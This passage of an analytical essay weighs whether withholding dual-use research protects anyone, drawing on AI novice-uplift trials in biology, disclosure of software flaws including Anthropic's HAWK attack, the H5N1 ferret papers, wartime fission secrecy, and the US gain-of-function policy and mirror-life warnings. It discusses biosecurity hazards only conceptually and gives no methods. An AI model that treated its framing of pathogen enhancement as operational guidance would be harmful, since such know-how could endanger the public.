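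On computer-based tasks the difference was much larger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology problems to ten people without a scientific background and 47 with scientific and programming experience. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, gives the underlying success rates as 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it. Those figures imply a ratio nearer 3.4, so the two calculations must differ, but they also show that participants with AI still usually failed. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes from this study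 and others that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

### Bad hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work requires manual skill that no chatbot can teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another by re-examining the conversations and notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made it look as if the rest had failed for lack of manual skill.

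According to the notebooks, however, many people had ordered the right materials along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, so up to 41 per cent of those with a sound plan succeeded, not 21 per cent. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 29 may have been more careful than the other participants, in which case better advice would help the others less than this figure suggests. Still, the reanalysis weakens the claim that the trial proves there is a barrier AI cannot lower.

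Jia and colleagues go further and argue that lab inexperience is a poor safeguard, since hundreds of thousands of people, including high-school students, learn the basic skills. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only those skills. That last claim is crucial, but it is hard to reconcile with the record of well-funded programmes that had far more than basic skills and still struggled. Jia and Rodriguez both published through SecureBio, and several of Zhang's co-authors also work there, so these three pieces of evidence are not fully independent.

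Automation may eventually reduce the need for practical skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and run the equipment, so the user needs much less practical expertise. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and dealt with several breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells. The skill had shifted from the person requesting the experiment to the people maintaining the machines, who could refuse a dangerous request if they noticed it.

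### Why there are so few trials

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they use safe tasks instead. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that success at a safe task does not always predict success at the dangerous one. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, making it easier than a real attempt. But their volunteers had four hours of training with AI and went home after each session, whereas a determined attacker could practise for months.

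Good trials are also slow. One of the people who ran the Boston trial wrote in METR's account that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models during the trial. Vaccaro and colleagues found that most earlier studies had too few participants or no proper comparison group. They want researchers to worry more than usual about missing a real effect, because wrongly concluding that a model is harmless could do far more damage than a false alarm.

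Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the other would complete the central tasks, and METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the trial's results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Hong and colleagues' estimates make an effect that large unlikely for the models of mid-2025. But those models are now well over a year old, and the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues identified are the sort that developers fix.

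### What stands in the way in each field

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the plutonium or enriched uranium. Governments can guard and count these materials and watch for the large plants that make them. A published design is therefore of little use to a country that has neither material, though it could be very useful to a group that had stolen some. Looking back on the Livermore experiment after the attacks of September 2001, Selden thought a technically skilled terrorist group with a lot of resources could build a bomb.

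Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that skill is one of the main barriers left in biology, because the starting materials are naturally abundant and the equipment is common. There is no scarce material to guard, as there is with plutonium. The case for withholding a biological method therefore depends on how quickly the skill is becoming easier to get. AI models may increasingly be able to tell beginners what to do next, and leaving a step out of a written method protects people less if a model can supply it. This is one reason some developers try to remove hazardous information from their training data. Mirror bacteria are a special case for now, because even the best laboratories lack the skill to make one.

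Attack software requires no rare material or hands-on skill. A program contains its author's skill, so other people can copy and run it without understanding it, and publishing a working attack comes close to handing out the weapon. Some attacks, such as those in Anthropic's lattice results, need more computing power than anyone has, but many run on an ordinary laptop. For those, it makes little sense to allow the knowledge and forbid the building, since writing the program may take an afternoon.

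The most advanced AI systems combine features of all these cases. Training one takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, a lot of electricity, and engineers who have learned from earlier attempts what tends to go wrong. A competitor who read every published paper would still lack most of that. Governments could in principle monitor large computing centres somewhat as they monitor reactors. Once training ends, though, anyone who copies the model file and has enough computing power can use it, including people who could never have trained the model. A limit on building therefore has to take effect before training ends, and afterwards the developer has to protect the file.

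## Does withholding protect anyone?

Keeping a method secret may protect nobody, even when the method is all an attacker lacks. The attacker may work it out alone, while defenders who could have prepared never hear of it. Whether withholding helps depends on which side would gain more from publication, and on whether the secret would last long enough for defenders to use the delay.

### Which side gains

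Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed a way to judge whether a publication will help attackers or defenders more. They were writing about AI research, but their factors apply to other fields too. They amount to five questions:

- Would people have the knowledge anyway? Publishing adds little for those who already have it, would soon discover it, or could get it from a colleague or a spy.
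- Can they use it? Some readers lack the skill, money or equipment to turn a paper into an attack or a defence.
- Will publication bring more people to work on a defence? A paper can attract hundreds of researchers to a problem that only its authors knew about.
- Is there a good defence to find? There usually is for a faulty program, but there may be none for a new pathogen.
- How hard is it to spread the defence? A software company can send a correction to millions of computers overnight, whereas vaccinating a population takes months or years.

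Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who become more dangerous when research is published because they are skilled enough to use it but would not have discovered it themselves. A leading weapons laboratory may fall outside this zone because it doesn't need the paper, and an amateur may fall outside it because they can't use the paper. AI models could change who falls into the zone by helping beginners use a paper and helping experts do without it.

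Shevlane and Dafoe worry that AI researchers have borrowed from computer security the conclusion that disclosure usually helps defenders more than attackers. They accept that this is often true of software flaws, but they think people in other fields have to check each factor behind that conclusion for themselves.

Withholding can delay defenders more than attackers. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) modelled the decision to release an AI system that both sides want. A hostile state may be able to steal it, copy it or build a substitute, while a small hospital's security team can only wait. If attackers usually get a substitute sooner than defenders do, restricting the system gives them a head start. Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything, because many opportunistic attackers have no other way to get such a system, and nobody can recall one after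 publishing it.

### Software flaws

The case for disclosure is strong in software because a defence nearly always exists and can be delivered over the internet. Disclosure also pressures companies that might otherwise leave their customers exposed. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that a company's chance of releasing a fix at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times once the flaw was public.

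Attackers respond to disclosure too. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied this in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, using 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users. During nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, they counted attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws. Some flaws were still secret, some were public but had no patch, and most had a patch.

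On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks. Attacks fell when a company patched a flaw that people already knew about, but when the patch was the first public sign of the flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. Even if a company says nothing about a flaw, the patch shows attackers what was wrong, and many users are slow to install it.

Attackers also used some flaws before anyone had published them. Attacks on these flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell quickly, which suggests that secrecy had been protecting attackers who already knew about the flaws. The decoys miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and the data are more than 20 years old, so the effects may be different today.

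Security researchers have mostly settled on giving a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to release a patch before they publish the details of a flaw. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical model that supports this compromise, in which neither secrecy nor instant disclosure was the best policy. But a deadline does not ensure that anyone installs the patch. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how well AI finds and fixes software flaws, cites evidence that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of the machines in businesses.

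Another approach is to let defenders search for flaws first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, but did not release it to the public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these organisations with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's rules already excluded. Those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. Attackers had been exploiting 1.4 per cent of their flaws within a month of disclosure, and this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms.

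That fall is less impressive than it looks, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. If firms disclose twice as many flaws and attackers use the same number, the share halves without anyone suffering fewer attacks. Still, opponents of disclosure would have feared that the extra disclosures would help attackers, and there was no visible sign that they did. Some of the benefit also reached firms without access. After the launch, outside researchers who had searched only the code of firms with access reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Mosk could not tell whether users installed the patches.

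### HAWK

Publishing an attack is safest before anyone relies on the system it breaks. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review in a competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs to choose new standards.

Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics could break it much faster, which would halve its security as cryptographers measure it. They did not have such a symmetry, and they presented their work as a reason for confidence in the designers' revised assumptions, but they also told readers what to look for.

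Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry and turned it into an attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The person guiding it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026 and published it on 28 July, with a program that breaks a small practice version. According to The Hacker News (2026), the program needs less than four hours on a powerful server. The attack reduced the estimated work of breaking the two full versions from 2<sup>150</sup> to 2<sup>108</sup> steps and from 2<sup>288</sup> to 2<sup>182</sup>, which is still far too many steps to carry out in either case.

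The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as NIST records in its list of candidates. They could have restored its strength by doubling its parameters, but it would have lost the efficiency that was its main attraction.

Shevlane and Dafoe's factors all favour publication here. Attackers gained nothing they could use, since no system depended on HAWK. Defenders had a complete remedy in choosing another scheme, and spreading that advice took almost no effort. Silence would also have been risky, because someone else could probably have found the attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that specialists already had. If Anthropic had kept quiet and NIST had adopted HAWK, people would have trusted a scheme much weaker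 than they believed.

The designers could respond so quickly partly because they had learned of the attack privately weeks earlier and had time to check it. Publishing the attack then warned everyone else who might have adopted the scheme. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026 are harder to judge because they affect ciphers already in use.

### The bird flu papers

Defenders had no such simple remedy in the dispute over H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in the United States and Japan had run the ferret experiments, using different methods, and submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed the papers and recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the work.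 It also wanted the government to find a way to share those details with scientists and health officials who needed them. The board could only advise, but the researchers and journals held the papers back while the argument continued.

The details were mainly the mutations and the methods that had produced them. Lewis and colleagues note that the mutations in Fouchier's virus had all appeared in natural strains, though not all in the same one. A well-equipped state laboratory might have found the combination itself, and an amateur probably could not have used it. The papers were most likely to help trained virologists who could make a virus from a description but could not repeat the original search. Few of them may want to start a pandemic, but one person could be enough to start it.

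Defenders wanted to know the mutations mainly to monitor wild birds for them, but critics pointed out that many countries tested few birds and often analysed the samples too late to act on the results. Even with a timely warning, governments would have needed a long time to make and distribute a vaccine.

On 30 March 2012 the board reversed its advice after reading revised papers and hearing new evidence, some of which was not public. Its members voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The majority now thought that the details would not immediately enable misuse and could improve monitoring, and that countries would prepare better for a pandemic if they shared information freely. The plan for restricted access had failed because officials found no practical way to send the details to some people and legally keep them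 from others.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the mutations and methods. The board had delayed publication by about six months and prompted some rewriting. The dispute also drew attention to the papers, so the board may have increased attackers' interest in the details it had first wanted to withhold.

No known attacker has used either paper in the 14 years since. That is evidence against a large risk, but only weak evidence against a small one. If publication had created a one in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, there would still have been a 98.6 per cent chance of no disaster in those 14 years.

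### The missing toxin sequence

In 2013, a journal let botulinum researchers withhold a toxin's genetic sequence, the kind of restriction the flu board had given up on. The journal agreed because the researchers thought no antitoxin worked against the toxin, but other laboratories could not easily test this without the sequence or the bacterium.

The false alarm ended after the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention examined the bacterium and found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types. Scientists published the sequence within about two years of the original announcement, when there was little reason left to withhold it.

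Judged by Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, secrecy probably hindered defenders more than attackers. Lewis and colleagues point out that terrorists would have needed considerable skill to turn the sequence into a weapon. Defenders, however, already had a remedy and only needed to learn that it worked.

Withholding the sequence also gave the discoverers an advantage over rival laboratories. Paul Keim, who had chaired the biosecurity board during the bird flu dispute, later wrote that it is unethical to impede competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives. The botulinum researchers may not have had such motives, but a scientist who alone holds a dangerous result has a private reason to withhold it, which strengthens the case for letting outsiders check the claim that it is dangerous.

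### Szilard's campaign for silence

The toxin sequence stayed secret long enough to hinder defenders, but physicists who wanted to hide nuclear fission from Germany had trouble keeping the secret at all. In 1936 Leo Szilard had assigned a patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. When German chemists reported in January 1939 that they had split uranium, he realised that a chain reaction might be possible if each split released spare neutrons, which could split more atoms. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was likely to look for these neutrons, and suggested that physicists might keep such results private.

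In March, Szilard and other physicists at Columbia University found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Joliot-Curie's group found the same and published it. The Columbia physicists asked the French to hold back further papers, but Joliot-Curie refused, and in April his group published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released. By the end of that month, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had written to the German authorities about the possible uses of uranium. The Columbia physicists saw no point in staying silent alone and published too. Any one laboratory could end the secrecy, so the least worried one decided for all of them, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

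A second attempt in 1940 worked better. War had made the danger obvious, and the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee that could ask for a delay. Authors could keep their original submission date, which protected their claim to have been first. Since recognition is the main reward scientists get for publishing, as Merton observed, this made delays much easier to accept. A paper by Louis Turner on a possible new source of atomic energy reached the *Physical Review* in May 1940, and the journal printed it in 1946.

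One withheld result may have been especially important. The reactors physicists were planning needed a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's measurements at Columbia suggested that sufficiently pure graphite would work. Fermi thought keeping this secret was absurd but eventually gave way to Szilard. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample contained impurities. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which came mainly from one plant in Norway that Allied saboteurs and bombers later attacked. If Fermi had published, Bothe would have had good reason to doubt his own result.

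Historians disagree about how much difference this made. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, recognised that impurities were a problem, but officials apparently thought purer graphite would cost too much. By 1942 the German army also doubted that anyone could build a bomb in time to affect the war, and the project received far fewer resources than the Manhattan Project. Fermi's silence probably deprived Germany of a chance to correct a mistake, but the project might well have failed anyway.

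### Reading the silence

The physicists' silence also gave the Soviet Union a clue to their work. Georgy Flerov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms occasionally split on their own. In early 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his work. He found no response. American journals no longer printed research on fission, and the field's best-known scientists had stopped publishing on it. Flerov concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one.

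Flerov's letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since 1941. But he had reached the right conclusion from what he found in a library. In Bostrom's terms, the Americans had protected the data while giving away the idea. They might have hidden the idea better if the same scientists had kept publishing harmless papers, but that would have taken time from urgent work and misled honest colleagues as well as enemies.

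People can also read too much into silence. Knodel traces some of the November 2026 rumours about encryption to the launch of CIRG, the group that reviewed Anthropic's lattice results. When its website appeared, with a list of respected cryptographers and a promise of a statement, some people took the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe. Such groups would attract less suspicion if they already existed and also issued statements about routine matters.

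### Independent rediscovery

A secret that nobody leaks or guesses can still end when someone else makes the same discovery. The groups in Paris and New York found the spare neutrons within weeks of each other because both had read about fission and asked the obvious next question. Merton later argued that such repeated discoveries are normal in science. A result that follows easily from published work is therefore likely to stay secret only briefly, whereas one that depended on an odd accident or a very expensive experiment may stay secret for years.

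For software, Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7 per cent of privately held, unpatched flaws each year. If that rate stayed constant, a flaw would remain secret for about 17 years on average, and the chance that someone else would find it during a 90-day deadline would be about 1.5 per cent. The estimate predates capable AI tools. It may also be too low, because attackers who find a flaw have good reason to keep it secret.

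Thousands of people can now ask the same AI model to examine the same program. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported in April that independent groups using AI were finding the same flaws while these were still meant to be secret. Lang offered this as further evidence for another participant's view, in the same discussion, that people should treat any flaw an AI model finds as already public. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security flaws in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, reach its developers more than once. Duplicate reports may mostly concern the easiest flaws, so this figure does not mean that a third of all flaws have several finders, but the old rate of duplicate discovery probably no longer holds.

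Deadlines make less sense if flaws stay secret so briefly. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that the 90-day practice rests on outdated assumptions, such as that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only person who knows about it. Some finders have already stopped coordinating. Jericho (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* that people disclosed several serious, easily exploited Linux flaws that spring without any coordination.

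Public records do not yet show the disaster these reports might suggest. Lbath and colleagues examined more than 300,000 records of software flaws from the past decade. The number disclosed more than doubled in 2026, but the times from report to patch and from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed. Attackers may already have had more flaws than they could use, or they may be slow to adopt new tools. For now, the evidence favors shorter deadlines and faster repairs over giving up on private notice.

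### What a delay is worth

People often object that withholding a method is pointless if someone will rediscover it anyway. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when they are right. Suppose a laboratory has found a method that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

- Yearly risk if published: there is a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people, or 10,000 deaths a year on average, until a defence exists.
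- Benefit of publication: doctors use the method in other research and save 1,000 lives a year.
- Time to rediscovery: another laboratory finds the method after five years and publishes it.
- Defence: researchers need three years from when they learn of the method to make a vaccine, which removes the danger completely.

The laboratory can publish now, tell nobody, or tell trusted vaccine researchers and publish when they have finished.

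| Choice | Expected deaths from attacks | Lives not saved because of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Tell nobody | 30,000 | 5,000 | 35,000 |
| Tell vaccine researchers, publish after three years | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Telling nobody is the worst choice. It only postpones the three dangerous years, because nobody starts on the vaccine until the other laboratory publishes. Meanwhile, doctors cannot use the method. Telling the vaccine researchers avoids the dangerous years. Whether secrecy is better or worse than publication therefore depends on what defenders do with the delay.

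Telling the vaccine researchers first would save lives even if rediscovery came early. If the other laboratory published after only one year, the researchers would still need two more, and there would be 21,000 deaths. That is far more than 3,000, but still fewer than if the work were published at once. No one can know the date of rediscovery in advance. If it were equally likely at any moment and took five years on average, there would be a 45 per cent chance of its happening before the vaccine was ready. Telling the researchers first would then save about 20,000 lives on average compared with publishing now, instead of the 27,000 saved if the vaccine were certain to come first. Commey therefore counts early private access as a real head start only if the chosen defenders finish before attackers get the capability and before its planned release.

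A lower risk can also reverse the answer. If the yearly chance of an attack were one in 20,000 instead of one in 1,000, publication would cause 500 deaths a year on average and save 1,000 lives, so the laboratory should publish immediately. HAWK was an extreme case because the risk from publishing was close to zero.

The calculation also assumes that a few trusted researchers would work as quickly as everyone together. If publication attracted enough people to finish the vaccine in one year, publishing now would lead to 10,000 deaths, and the advantage of telling only the trusted group would shrink from 27,000 lives to 7,000. It would shrink further if someone in the group might leak the method. The botulinum researchers were in an even worse position, because the remedy already existed and a delay could only postpone the tests that would reveal it.

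If no defence were possible, telling nobody would be much more attractive. Publication would then cause 10,000 deaths a year indefinitely, and each year of silence would prevent those deaths but lead to 1,000 others. Even if another laboratory was certain to publish after five years, keeping quiet until then would save a net 45,000 lives.

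## Can research stop short of building? Pathogens and mirror life

A secret usually loses its value once somebody else makes the same discovery. A rule against building can remain useful after that, which is a large part of its appeal, but it has to distinguish learning from building. That is hard when people learn by building, as they do when they train AI models. The bird flu researchers, too, found out whether H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals by making a virus that did.

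### When the experiment is the hazard

Hans Jonas held that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity. In a 1976 paper, *Freedom of Scientific Inquiry and the Public Interest*, he argued that freedom of thought doesn't cover everything a scientist does in a laboratory. Scientists claim freedom of inquiry as part of freedom of thought, and thinking about the world doesn't change it. That defence suited an astronomer watching the planets, but modern experimenters, in his view, have to act on the world to learn about it, and their actions may harm people before anyone has decided how to use the results.

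Jonas had come to this question through medicine, the main subject of *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1976), an essay he first published in 1969. Hardly anyone thinks a doctor's curiosity justifies infecting a patient without consent. An experiment with a contagious germ can likewise expose people far outside the laboratory without their consent.

A defender of free inquiry can reply that scientists can get most knowledge by safer means. Virologists can study parts of a virus that cannot reproduce, compare strains that already exist in nature, or model a mutation's effect on a computer. These methods leave some doubt about how a whole virus would behave, but health officials choosing which strains to watch can often act on a good estimate. Jonas's objection is strongest where no safe substitute gives a good enough answer and people have to choose between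 going without the knowledge and running the risk.

### Asilomar

Molecular biologists faced this choice in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg postponed his laboratory's planned experiment with a tumour virus after it alarmed another scientist. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain other experiments, including giving bacteria new genes for toxins and joining DNA from tumour viruses to other DNA. The voluntary pause seems to have held.

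In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter containment for experiments that looked more dangerous. Containment included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and restricted rooms, and the use of bacteria so weakened that they should die outside the laboratory. They still wanted scientists to defer a few kinds of experiment, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

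The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them over the next few years as experience suggested that most of the work was safe. In August 2026 it proposed a replacement. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover natural germs that cause human disease as well as modified organisms, and would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, even projects that others fund.

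Asilomar is a good precedent for pausing, but it did not separate learning from building, since its participants let people build under containment and learn from the results. That is reasonable when the first versions will probably be weak and the world could recover from an escape. The participants also left biological weapons off the agenda, so their precautions covered accidents but not deliberate harm.

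### Pausing the money

In the summer of 2014 a US government laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. That October the government paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new abilities. The pause covered work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Officials asked researchers who already had grants for such work to pause it voluntarily.

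The pause covered only three kinds of virus, but it still affected work that officials decided they wanted. The NIH let ten of the 21 projects initially affected continue. Officials ended the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing the riskiest proposals one by one. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has since argued that publishing general information about such reviews would give people more confidence in them.

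President Trump suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025 while officials wrote a permanent policy. They issued it on 20 July 2026. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

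- making the agent more harmful, which expressly includes creating mirror organisms
- disrupting useful immune responses or the protection that a vaccine gives against it
- helping it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that has died out

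The ban applies only if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious damage to farming. If an experiment might reach one of the seven outcomes, an independent panel must first conclude that the ban does not cover it, and the researchers must explain how they will change the experiment to avoid the outcome. Unlike at Asilomar, no amount of containment can make a banned experiment eligible for federal money.

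The policy distinguishes learning from building in one place. Researchers may use computers to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concerns. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make the agent. This protects a great deal of useful research, but it may also let people publish designs that someone else could build.

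Researchers who find that their work may meet the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may also hold an institution responsible for what its employees do. Each institution must certify that it complies. The policy makes this certification "material" to payment, a term from the law on defrauding the government.

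The largest gap in the policy is privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal funds must report dangerous work that others pay for, but the government only "strongly encouraged" everyone else to adopt similar checks. Refusing might affect their chances of getting federal money later, but that wouldn't matter to a company that doesn't want any. A privately funded laboratory could therefore make a mirror bacterium without violating the policy. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation, and has asked a working group to consider options.

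### A vague line

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH's director welcomed the policy as the first explicit government-wide ban on research that could significantly endanger American lives. Others thought it unclear what the policy banned. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying that the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Another critic thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases.

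Lipsitch's complaint seems fair. Many routine experiments change which species a microbe can infect, for instance when researchers adapt a human virus to mice so they can test a drug. Whether the ban covers such work depends almost entirely on what counts as a significant consequence for society, and two careful reviewers could disagree. The government deliberately replaced lists of dangerous organisms with a judgement about risk. A list is clearer but misses organisms nobody has thought of, and until recently it would have missed mirror bacteria.

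The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy banned such broad categories of research that it would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported similar worries among infectious disease and biosafety experts. The policy allows the development of vaccines and other essential medical products, but researchers may not know at the start of a project whether it will lead to one.

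Much therefore depends on each agency's guidance. The policy gave funding agencies until 17 November to explain the rules to institutions, and departments until mid-January 2027 to issue guidance suited to their own work. NIH told researchers in a 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that it was working with the rest of the government to put the policy into effect. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the guidance and the review bodies are in place.

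### The warning about mirror life

Mirror bacteria are an unusual test for a ban on building because scientists proposed the ban before anyone could build the bacteria. Some of those scientists had wanted to build them. According to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an April 2026 article in *MIT Technology Review*, participants in a 2019 workshop supported work towards mirror organisms, but many researchers had changed their minds by 2024. Two of them say in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that the prospect had excited them until they learned how deadly such bacteria might be in the wild.

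In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries published their warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), in the journal *Science*. They reported that most of them had begun as sceptics. They wrote that they could not rule out deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, but they did not estimate how likely such a catastrophe was.

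Ordinary bacteria constantly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them, partly by recognising the shapes of their molecules. It also cuts up their proteins and displays the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted this cutting and have not reliably prompted antibodies. If the same is true of a whole mirror bacterium, they argue, it might survive inside the body without any special adaptation to its host.

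A mirror bacterium would also need food. Many nutrients have a handedness that it could not easily use, but others have none, and Adamala and colleagues think the body and the environment contain enough of these for common bacteria to grow. Plants may be vulnerable too. The plant scientist Jonathan Jones told TSL, a plant research laboratory in Britain, that plants' immune receptors would most likely not detect mirror bacteria.

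Outside the body, mirror bacteria might resist viruses, predators and the antibiotics that rival microbes produce. They could then persist in soil and water even if they grew slowly, and keep infecting people, animals and plants.

Adamala and colleagues considered the kind of biological containment that Asilomar had recommended. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a substance found only in the laboratory. But the bacterium might evolve to survive without it, or someone might make a mistake. Someone else could also remove the safeguard on purpose, which Adamala and colleagues think would be fairly easy compared with making the first mirror bacterium. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

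### What the dissenters dispute

Several specialists think the danger is exaggerated. One presentation published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, challenges almost every step of the argument. The presenter concluded that the probability of a catastrophe is "likely much lower" than others have argued. Some single-celled predators filter their food regardless of its handedness, and some of the body's natural antibiotics work mainly through electric charge. Mirror-image versions of the tools that disease-causing bacteria use to attack human cells would not fit those cells.

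The presenter also described a way to study the growth of mirror bacteria without making any. By symmetry, an ordinary bacterium fed on mirror-image nutrients should grow as a mirror bacterium would on ordinary ones. One species the presenter's team tested grew far more slowly on mirror-image nutrients. The presenter called this an extreme example of a general pattern.

Zhu (2025), whose group at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, raised another doubt in *Nature*. A whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than its separate parts, because the sugars on a bacterium's surface vary in handedness more than its proteins and DNA do. Zhu also stressed that making a mirror bacterium is a long way off. His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids.

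These are reasons to lower the estimated risk, but none shows that a mirror bacterium would be safe. Adamala and colleagues worry that it might multiply simply because nothing stopped it, and they do not assume that it would attack human cells as a specialised germ does. Even a little growth inside the body could be harmful. A UK government analysis found that nobody knows whether a mirror bacterium's ability to evade immunity would outweigh its weaker ability to cause disease.

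Being far off doesn't make mirror life safe either. One expert in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) does not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody has come close to making mirror life. That is a good reason not to expect an accident next year, but we can infer little from it about what would happen after someone succeeded. A rule against building mirror life is also easiest to agree on before anyone has invested heavily in it.

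Suppose the dissenters are right and a mirror bacterium would have only a one in 10,000 chance of killing a tenth of humanity. That still means 80,000 deaths on average. To justify this risk, its makers would need to expect a large benefit they could not get another way.

### What a ban would cost

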